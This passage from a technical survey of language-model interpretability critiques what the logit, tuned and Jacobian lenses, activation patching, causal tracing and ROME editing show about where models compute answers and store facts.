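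Probing can also rule out missing information as the reason for a mistake. Zhang and colleagues probed ten models on the grid problems alone, so that differences in wording between tasks couldn't help the probes. A probe on the activations of one model, Emu3, predicted whether the path ended ahead of or behind its start with an accuracy of 0.904, compared with 0.67 for always guessing the more common answer. Emu3 answered only 12–18% of the same problems correctly. This information isn't enough to solve every problem, but the model's failures can't all be due to missing information about the path.

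To monitor a model for deception or wrong answers, it may be enough that a probe can read the relevant information. It is then convenient if probe performance is similar across layers, because the choice of layer matters little. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 44% of the way through each network before measuring any others, and its average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

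## The logit lens and later methods of reading intermediate layers

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no labeled examples and no advance choice of what to look for. Researchers often say a model reaches its answer at the first layer where the lens ranks that answer highest. That layer depends on the lens as well as the model, and newer lenses often give a different layer.

### The logit lens

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, we can write the model's real logits in terms of the stream at any layer l and compare them with the lens:

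logits = W_U N(h(l) + everything that layers l to L − 1 add)

logit lens at l = W_U N(h(l))

The logit lens sets the later layers' contributions to zero. It therefore assumes that all layers use the same coordinates as the output, so that "Paris" has the same direction in the middle of the network as in the unembedding. Rescaling the whole vector leaves the ranking of words unchanged, so the growth of the residual stream does not cause a problem here.

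Content tends to appear late in the logit lens because earlier layers can represent it in a form that the lens doesn't detect. Suppose layer 10 computes the answer, Paris, but writes it along a direction that the unembedding doesn't associate with any word. Layer 20 then moves it to the direction for "Paris". The logit lens shows no sign of Paris until layer 20, and the curve looks the same as if layer 20 had computed the answer.

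The coordinates a model uses to represent information change with depth. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the covariance of activations at different layers of Pythia 12B. After they removed two outlier dimensions that first appear at layer 4, the similarity between layers fell smoothly with the distance between them. In many cases the covariance also changed sharply at the final layer. The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as this final layer.

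The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but less well on some other models. In one GPT-Neo-2.7B example, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version that keeps the network's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half of the layers is often the input token.

The lens also favors some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gives each token over many texts and compared this with the final layer's average. The two averages would match if the lens were unbiased, even if it were wrong about individual texts. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, which means the lens underestimates the probability of a typical output token by a factor of 16 to 32 on average (2^4 to 2^5). By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model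 is about 75 times larger.

This bias can distort comparisons between facts. If the lens underrates "France" and overrates "Germany" throughout the middle layers, "Germany" will appear earlier even if the model computes both at the same depth.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected these problems by training a small map for each layer:

tuned lens at l = W_U N(A_l h(l) + b_l)

The matrix A_l translates layer l's coordinates into the output's, and the vector b_l approximates what the later layers add on average. Training adjusts both to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the correct answer, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model doesn't know.

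The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens and had much less vocabulary bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked nearly as well on nearby layers, which suggests that coordinates change gradually between layers. The directions that most affected the lens also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

But a good prediction of the output doesn't show that layer l already contains that prediction, because the map can supply part of it. If h(l) contains nothing useful, the lens does best by giving every token its average probability. b_l can do this alone, and the top prediction will then be a common word such as "the".

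A_l can also compute something that the model computes only later. Suppose the state at layer 10 represents "France" and "capital", and the model retrieves "Paris" at layer 20. States like this often precede "Paris" in the training texts, so A_l can learn to map them directly to "Paris". The lens then outputs "Paris" at layer 10, before the model has retrieved it.

### Common words in early layers

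The first of these problems affects a prominent claim about early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models predicting words in Wikipedia articles. In Pythia-6.9B, the top choice at the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% at the output. Almost 80% of those early choices changed by the final layer. They conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them as context accumulates.

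They reason that a common word is the best guess for a model with little information about the context. That argument applies better to the lens than to the model. The lens was trained on its prediction at layer 1, but the model was trained only on its final output, so the model has no direct incentive to form a guess at layer 1. A lens that always showed one common word would also differ from the model's final prediction most of the time.

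Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how much b_l contributes to the tuned lens's readouts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, removing b_l made these readouts almost identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage there came from b_l, which is the same for every text. If this is also true of Pythia-6.9B, the early preference for common words mostly comes from the lens.

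Gupta and colleagues say that ablations of the tuned lens confirm that their results reflect information in early layers. But a lens can use that information to predict "the" even if the model itself has not guessed "the" at that point.

On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed the valid options (A, B, C and D) reaching the top ranks by the middle layers, before the model settled on one. Their most convincing check tested this without the lens, by copying the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. The switch occurred near the layer where the lens showed that all the valid options had reached the top. This supports the lens's timing for that transition, but it doesn't test the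 claim about common words at layer 1.

They also found that function words and punctuation reached the top ranks earliest, but this may reflect b_l, which favors those tokens. In answers such as "New York City", the first token appeared much later than the rest. This is harder to attribute to b_l, since "York" isn't one of the most common tokens. A simple explanation is that "York" is easy to predict from "New".

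### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues derive their map from the model's own derivatives, without training it to predict anything:

J_l = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Jacobian lens at l = W_U N(J_l h(l))

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix describing how a small change at layer l changes the final state. J_l is the average of this matrix over positions and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The top words in the readout are those that a state like h(l, t) tends to make the model output, at position t or later. If J_l is the identity, the result is the logit lens.

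This lens has no b_l to supply common words, but it can still include some later computation. If adding "France" to the stream makes the model more likely to output "Paris" in many texts, J_l will map part of "France" to "Paris". Averaging over texts on different subjects weakens this effect but does not rule it out.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. In one example from Sonnet 4.5, whose depth they number from 0 to 100, the intermediate step is "Mars" and the answer is "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at similar depths, but only meaningless fragments below depth 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from depth 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared only as a lower-ranked word, if at all.

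On all six sets, the Jacobian lens found the intermediate step most often, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On prompts like the Mars example, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. But through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The researchers don't consider this a defect, since the lens is meant to show intermediate steps.

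### The middle band

Using the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5 into three parts. Up to a depth of about 38, readouts are mostly noise. Between about 38 and 92, they contain concepts that persist across neighboring tokens and often don't appear in the output. For example, when the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits and then copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word at several of these depths. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next token.

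Several statistics change at about the same boundaries. These include how often the readout matches the next token, how strongly it favors a few words, and how long the top word persists from one position to the next. Because they all come from the same lens, their agreement does not rule out an artifact, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

They also varied the method by holding attention patterns fixed, counting only effects on the current position or only on later ones, replacing the mean with the median, and leaving out the network's last layer. The lens's ability to find intermediate steps changed little, and it beat the other two with as few as 10 texts. The readouts therefore don't depend on one particular version of the method. But every variant connects an early layer to the end of the network with a single linear map, so none of them tests whether distance causes the early noise.

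Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment that didn't use the lens. They replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. At each layer, they measured where the resulting state fell on the line between the states for the two pure inputs, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In early layers, the state moved smoothly as the mixture changed. From a depth of about 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

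This is good evidence that something in the network changes near the start of the middle band, but it does not show that earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words. When the input was unambiguous, the country's name began to appear in the Jacobian lens after only a few layers.

### Absent content or a poor fit

The readings from early layers may be noisy because those layers don't yet contain concepts in a form that leads to words, or because they contain them in a form that the averaged map can't translate. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

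*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect a poor fit. If activations followed a normal distribution, J_l would be the slope of the best linear approximation to everything the later layers do. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and the later layers aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both shrank as the source layer approached the output. Yan and colleagues attribute the lens's failure in early layers to these errors. The larger errors there show that the map is less accurate, but not that it misses any particular concept.

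Averaging can also cancel real effects. Suppose a change at an early layer raises the logit for "Paris" by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the rest. Its average effect is zero, so the change doesn't appear in the readout. Wang and Reid's *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that averaged derivatives shrink over long distances because the derivatives for different prompts point in different directions. Yan and colleagues found that individual derivatives are larger in early layers than in late ones. Together, these results are what we would expect if large effects were canceling, though the two studies used different models.

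Wang and Reid also provide the clearest case of a lens creating a false depth profile. They studied models that run the same layers repeatedly, such as Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation during the first three passes, but lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed meaningful content from the second pass onward, including "Italy" for a riddle about a country shaped like a boot. The earlier passes looked empty because the averaged map couldn't carry concepts from one pass to the next. They attribute this loss to how each pass re-encodes the previous pass's result, not to distance alone.

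Huginn, the other looped model, runs a four-layer block 16 times. When Wang and Reid aimed lenses at only four depths, 32 layers showed no relevant words, and the number of relevant words seemed to grow with depth. When they aimed a lens at the end of every repetition, every layer showed some, and the number stayed roughly level through most of the network. The apparent growth came from uneven distances between the layers and the lenses' targets.

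This correction is difficult to apply to an ordinary transformer, because training makes only its final state readable by the unembedding, whereas Ouro's training does this for the state at the end of each pass. A lens that targets layer 24 of 64 would span fewer layers, but the layer 24 state would still have to be translated into words.

The lens can still be useful across many layers, however. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, a map spanning 39 layers matched the model's top token only 2% of the time but still recovered "Italy" from the riddle. With the full lens, content appeared around layers 20–23, about a third of the way through the model and close to the boundary in Sonnet 4.5. This is evidence that the method finds the middle band repeatably, but a second measurement with the same kind of lens can't establish why the early layers look empty.

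The apparent absence of content below layer 20 in Qwen also depends on a cutoff. Wang and Reid counted a word only if its coefficient was at least 5% of the stream's norm. Without the cutoff, their procedure found words at every depth, though with very small coefficients in the early layers.

They also argue that the Jacobian lens can't detect content that isn't influencing the next token, which is too strong as a general rule because J_l is an average over other texts. A concept that isn't influencing the next token can still appear if its direction usually affects what the model says, as "orange" did while Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence. A concept stored along a direction that rarely affects the output would not appear, so at any depth an empty readout is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

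### The failure on GPT-2

An independent test of the Jacobian lens on two small models gave the opposite result to the test on Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the token's median rank was in the thousands under the Jacobian lens and no worse than 43 under the logit lens.

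The Jacobian lens did worse on GPT-2 partly because next-token prediction is the wrong test for it. Gurnee and colleagues had already found it worst at this task in Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 is also one of the models on which the logit lens works well, as Belrose and colleagues noted, so there was less for a new lens to correct. But neither point explains why the Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, since it is supposed to reflect what the model may say later.

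Averaging over the first tokens of each text explains some of the Jacobian lens's poor performance. The first token's vector in GPT-2 is extremely long, and leaving out the first 32 positions when fitting the lens improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. The Jacobian lens still performed worse at every layer. Increasing the number of texts in the test from 30 to 150 made little difference.

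Both lenses scored better when they favored common tokens. GPT-2's output step adds a constant for each token that tends to favor common ones. Subtracting this constant worsened the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, so the constant accounted for much of the lens's apparent success there. The Jacobian lens's rank also worsened, from 2,759 to 40,992. When only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l were kept, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top tokens across 60 prompts included only nine different ones, all filler such as commas and spaces, so a lens can score well on rank without showing anything about the text.

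The test didn't include prompts with a known intermediate step, so it doesn't show whether the Jacobian lens can find unspoken concepts in GPT-2. The lens can find them in larger models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) applied it to five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one example, the answer was "event horizon" and required "black hole" as an intermediate concept. The lens ranked "black" eighth at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. The study examined only a middle band of layers chosen in advance, so its results support the claim that this band has readable content but don't show how the band compares with earlier layers.

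### Different onsets in the same model

Different methods can place the apparent start of a computation many layers apart. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, on prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The logit lens never ranked the correct next item first before layer 18, and its accuracy reached 0.60 at layer 20. A small nonlinear network, trained to adjust each layer's state before the output step, had an accuracy of 0.91 at layer 5. Across the tasks compared, the tuned lens placed the onset only two to five layers earlier than the logit lens did.

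Billa concludes that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly long before the logit lens can show it. The probe may instead be computing the answer itself. It was trained on correct answers, not on the model's predictions, so it can learn to map a state that contains "Wednesday" to "Thursday".

The probe's scores support this explanation. At its best layer, it was right on 95% of the sequence prompts, compared with 78% for the model. On prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the probe scored 100% and the model 60%. The probe therefore can't be reading only answers that the model goes on to give. The model may contain correct answers that it fails to use, or the probe may be supplying them itself, and these results don't show which.

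On two other tasks, opposites and analogies, the logit lens seemed to detect the answer before the probe did. This opposite order is also hard to interpret because Billa set the threshold at 10% accuracy for the lens and 50% for the probe, a difference that could reverse the order by itself.

A tuned lens made a larger difference in Oskin (2026), *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*. The paper's 12-layer model, whose components are designed to be easy to interpret, completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". When Oskin decoded each component's output with the logit lens, the link from "best" to "worst" appeared only at layers 9–11. With the tuned lens, "worst" was among the words promoted at layer 3, and "opposite" appeared at layer 5.

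The six-layer shift reflects the choice of position as well as the choice of lens. Oskin applied the logit lens at the final position, but applied the tuned lens at the position where each component's output looked most relevant to the task. This gives a related word more chances to appear in the tuned lens results. At layer 3, "worst" was only the fifth word listed, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". The result also comes from a single prompt in an unusual model.

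| Model and content | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, next item in a sequence | Layer 18 | 2–5 layers earlier | Nonlinear probe: above 0.9 at layer 5 |
| Oskin's 12-layer model, link from "best" to "worst" | Layer 9 | Layer 3 | Not tested |
| Sonnet 4.5, unspoken intermediate steps (depth 0–100) | About 62 | Often missed | Jacobian lens: about 38 |

### Depth statements that survive a change of lens

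Claims about the exact layer where an answer first appears are the least secure, but different methods can still narrow the range. The logit lens has no trained parts of its own, so if it ranks an uncommon word such as "Thursday" first on many prompts where that word is correct, the answer is already in the residual stream in a form the output step can use. By this test, Gemma-2-2B has the answer by about layer 20 on most of the sequence prompts. The nonlinear probe shows that the information needed to work out the answer is available by layer 5. Neither result identifies the layer where the model turns that information into the answer.

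The order of the steps is better supported than their exact depths. In Sonnet 4.5, both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens show "Mars" before "red", but the depth at which intermediate steps first become readable differs between the two methods. The tuned lens mostly skips the intermediate step, so its results don't contradict this order, but they aren't enough on their own to conclude that the model reaches its answer directly.

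All three lenses also indicate that the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5 represent the next token. Their agreement is partly by construction, because all three maps approach the identity at the output. The evidence that early layers contain no concepts, or that they predict common words, is much weaker, because a poor fit or a trained constant could produce the same readouts.

The best-supported boundaries also appear without a lens. The change near a depth of 38 in Sonnet 4.5 appears in the experiment with mixed countries, and the shift from collecting options to choosing between them in Pythia-6.9B appears when researchers transplant states between questions. In both cases, the evidence supports a change in how the network processes its input around that depth, but does not show that the relevant content was absent before it.

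## Activation patching and the location of facts

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that tests which internal states a model's answer to a factual prompt depends on. It is the main source of the claim that language models store facts in the MLPs of their middle layers.

### Causal tracing step by step

Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. In the third run, they add the noise again but replace the state at one layer and one position with the state saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that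 point as usual.

The result is often given as a fraction:

recovery = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

P is the probability of the correct next token. In one GPT-J example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. A restored state that raised it to 0.462 would have a recovery of 0.5.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. (An appendix to the same paper gives a figure that implies only 6.5 points.)

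To find out which part was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention steps separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the best window centered on layer 17, while attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the prompt's last token, attention mattered more, and its best window was centered on layer 32.

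"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) proposes that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. Some facts don't fit this average pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

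### Forced end points

The architecture determines parts of a tracing curve, regardless of what the model has learned. At the last token of the prompt, the input vector h(0) is identical in the clean and corrupted runs because the noise affects only the subject, so restoring it gives a recovery of exactly 0. The model computes its prediction only from h(L), the vector at that token after the last layer, so restoring h(L) gives a recovery of exactly 1.

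At the subject's last token, recovery must be 0 at the final layer, because no layers remain to carry information from there to the end of the prompt. If the subject is a single token, restoring h(0) removes all the noise, so recovery starts at 1. If the subject is longer, its other tokens are still noisy, so recovery can start lower and rise as attention moves information from them to the last token.

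| Restored position | Recovery at h(0) | Recovery at h(L) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Subject's only token | 1 | 0 |
| Last token of a longer subject | Depends on the name | 0 |
| All positions together | 1 | 1 |

Any model that first assembles a long name at the name's last token and later sends information about it to the end of the prompt can produce a peak in the patching curve between these two transfers. The curve can reveal the depth at which each transfer happens.

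Activation patching of the residual stream can't show where a model looks up a fact. Take two invented networks that complete "The capital of Japan is", treating "Japan" as one token. In the first, an MLP at layer 10 looks up "Tokyo" at the subject token, and attention at layer 25 copies "Tokyo" to the last token. In the second, attention at layer 25 copies only the identity of the country, and an MLP at layer 30 looks up the capital at the last token. In both networks, patching the subject token gives a recovery of 1 until layer 25 and 0 afterward, while patching the last token gives 0 until layer 25 and 1 afterward.

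Another experiment by Meng and colleagues can distinguish these networks. They restored a state at the subject's last token but held all later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, though restoring states in higher layers mostly still did. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference. In the invented example, freezing the MLP outputs at the subject token would block recovery in the first network but not in the second.

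The same team repeated the test on GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Freezing attention at the subject's last token again did not change the curve, even though restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers of that model had a strong effect, which might suggest that attention retrieves the facts.

The freezing experiment is better evidence for the MLPs' role than the peak, because it compares two versions of the same restoration at the same depth. However, the results of the two versions must converge in the highest layers, where few MLPs remain to be frozen. The frozen MLPs also keep adding the outputs they computed from the noisy name. Some of the lost recovery may therefore come from these outputs interfering with the restored state, rather than from a missing lookup.

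### Noise and swapped subjects

The peak also depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL, but swapped the subject for a similar one of the same length, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five MLPs at a time at the subject's last token. Adding noise produced a clear peak near layer 16, but swapping the subject produced hardly any. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

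Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states unlike any that occurred in training. They tested GPT-2 small on predicting "Mary" after a sentence about Mary and John. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise split the heads' attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that control the copying recovered the whole difference between the two names' logits after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

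The two methods also remove different information. Noise hides everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark, while swapping in the Colosseum preserves whatever the two landmarks share. Restoring a clean state after noise could therefore raise the probability of "Paris" simply by making every city more likely. This can't fully explain the peak, because the peak also appeared when Zhang and Nanda measured the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", which an equal boost to all cities would not change.

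They do not conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did. Meng and colleagues also tried several other kinds of noise, including noise that matched the real distribution of token vectors, and saw similar curves each time. But tests with noise don't show what happens when the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence.

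The choice of tokens to corrupt also affects the results. On the name task, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the heads that copy the answer when they corrupted only the second mention of "John". When they corrupted the first mention of each name, almost every version of the method found all three heads.

### Restoration windows and output scores

Restoring ten layers at once blurs a depth profile, because one important MLP can raise the curve at ten neighboring points. The window is also shorter at the ends of the network. In GPT-2 XL it covers six layers at the bottom and five at the top, which can lower both ends of the curve and make the middle look more important.

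Joint restoration can also make the peak higher. Zhang and Nanda compared it with restoring each MLP separately and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. When they restored single layers, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. They suggest that restoring a window may block corrupted information passing between its layers, or that several layers may jointly produce an effect that no single layer can.

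Measuring effects in probability can exaggerate a joint effect even if the layers don't interact. Suppose the correct token has one competitor, whose logit is 4 higher, so the correct token's probability is 1.8%. Restoring any one of ten MLPs raises the correct token's logit by 0.4 and its probability by 0.9 points, so the ten separate effects add up to about 9 points. Restoring all ten together makes the logits equal and the probability 50%, a gain of 48 points. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of separate effects whichever score they used, so probability is not the only cause of the difference.

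The choice of score also affects which token seems to matter. The table compares the total effect of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Last token ÷ middle tokens, by probability | Last token ÷ middle tokens, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When the input is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured by logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total effect. The claim that the model looks up facts at the last token of the name therefore depends partly on using probability as the score.

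Measuring probability can also hide components that lower the correct answer's score. On the name task, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 after a swap, so restoring a component could not lower it by more than 0.03. One head known to suppress the correct name scored −0.022, just short of the −0.027 detection threshold. Zhang and Nanda recommend using swapped prompts and logit differences where possible, and restoring single layers before trying windows of several layers.

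### Gradient approximations

Patching every component separately is slow. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching replaces these separate runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · (slope of the output with respect to a)

Here a is a component's activation, and the slope comes from the clean run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common situations in which the estimate misses important components.

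Attribution patching uses slopes to estimate a patch's effect, and the estimate can be far too small when attention is saturated, meaning that a head gives nearly all its attention to one token. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and its score for the first is higher by 6, so that token gets 99.75% of the attention. The slope there is only about 0.0025 per unit of score difference. If a patch changes the difference from 6 to −6, almost all the attention moves to the other token, but the estimate predicts a change of only 3 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention exactly and using the slope only for the rest of the network.

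The other kind of error arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4, the total is 1. An estimate that makes the indirect effect 25% too large gives a total of 0, so the component seems irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate, setting the slope through a different layer to zero each time, then average the absolute values. In Pythia-12B, this recovered some badly underestimated components. Two of the three they highlight had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation, but the third had no direct effect.

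This second error can distort a depth profile, because a component has an indirect effect only if other components come after it. Cancellation can therefore hide components in early and middle layers but not the last MLP. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to patch first, and the patching removes false positives. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to look for any that the estimates missed.

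Direct attribution takes even less compute, but it can't replace patching. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the two in reward models, which score a response with a single number and guide the training of other models. The average rank correlation between a component's direct contribution to the score and its patching effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Some disagreement is expected, because only patching includes indirect effects. But with correlations this low, a ranking by direct contribution gives almost no information about which components patching would select.

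### Checking that a patch works

A patch that restores everything that differs between two runs should reproduce the clean run exactly. This test, called an identity patch, can reveal a faulty patching procedure before anyone interprets the depth profile it produces.

Labiosa and colleagues ran an identity patch in their study of prompts containing typos and similar errors. They restored the clean states at all layers and required that the model then answer at least 80% of the failed prompts correctly.

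| Model | Failed prompts recovered by the identity patch |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% at most |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% |

Half the models failed, possibly because a typo can change how a word splits into tokens, and then positions in the two runs no longer match. Subject swaps of equal length avoid this.

The failures affect the study's main conclusion. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, patching worked best at layers where the typos had changed the activations least, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. In Gemma-2-9B, the correlation was positive (0.39). Labiosa and colleagues reasonably set this exception aside because Gemma failed the check, but we still don't know whether Gemma really works differently.

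Passing the check doesn't make every score meaningful either. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching a single layer recovered 73% of failed prompts when the layer was in the early third of the network and 42% when it was in the late third. Patching in random noise recovered 20.5%, so about half of the late layers' recovery could occur without any information from the clean run.

A recovery above 1 can be another warning sign. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to the same question. At each layer, Marín copied the state from the correct run into the incorrect run and measured how far the correct token's logit recovered. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was around 1 or higher at every layer, including the first, and averaged 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín excluded the model after tracing these values to a misalignment in the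 code, which had inserted nearly final states at every layer.

If the runs differ only in the added token, the state at that token is the only difference between them at any layer. Copying it should make the rest of the two runs identical, so a valid patch should give a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer. Marín argues instead that a valid patch at the first layer can't recover the answer. The values above 1 in StableLM-2 indicate an error, but the flat curve does not. The two models that Marín kept do worse on this test, with average recovery near 0 in LLaMA-2 13B and about 0.2 in Mistral 7B. Marín concludes that no single layer restores the answer in these models, but the patches in both models may also have been faulty.

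A valid patch can have a recovery above 1. Suppose one component adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, another subtracts 1, and the corruption removes both contributions. The clean run's logit is then 2 above the corrupted run's. Restoring only the first component adds 3, for a recovery of 1.5. The recovery exceeds 1 because the second component normally offsets part of the first one's effect.

A correctly implemented patch can still create states the model never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three methods: adding an average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with its reconstruction from a learned dictionary of features, and swapping learned directions between runs. The altered states differed more from natural states than two samples of natural states differed from each other, even when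 the model behaved as intended. Causal tracing copies whole states from a real run, so each restored state is natural by itself, but the states around it are noisy.

Nadaf's software flags patched states that are unusually far from natural ones. It classifies flagged states as probably harmless if they have little effect on the output and possibly spurious if they have a large effect. Reporting this distance for every layer would show whether the effect of patching peaks at the layers where the patched states are least natural.

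### Tracing and editing

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best where the tracing effect is large. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the recovery from restoring five MLPs at a time and took the highest value over all tokens at each layer. They then used ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, to insert a false answer at nine layers, one at a time. ROME changes one matrix in one MLP so that the activity for the subject produces a new vector, which the researchers optimize to make the model give the new answer.

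Hase and colleagues found that at layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor could predict.

| Predictor | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
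| Both | 94.8% |

This result is partly a ceiling effect, because edits succeeded almost completely at every layer except the last, leaving little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured whether edits carried over to paraphrases and left related facts unchanged. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variance was left to explain.

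Tracing was most helpful for an editing task designed to resemble it, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer even with noise added to the subject. Even on that task, editing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing layers from the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing measures where the model's states carry information about a fact, while editing tests where a change can override that information. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some of them do. On this interpretation, their results are evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit, but they do not show that the tracing results are wrong.

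*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an edit that works differently from the original fact. The unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". A related word first enters the logit lens's top ten at layer 39, and "South" reaches first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already in first place at layer 24. This is only one prompt read with one lens, but it suggests that the network reaches the edited answer more directly than the original one.

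### Rephrased prompts

A stored fact should presumably stay in the same place when someone rephrases the question. Benz and colleagues traced several wordings of the same facts in GPT-2 XL and recorded the layer with the strongest effect.

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
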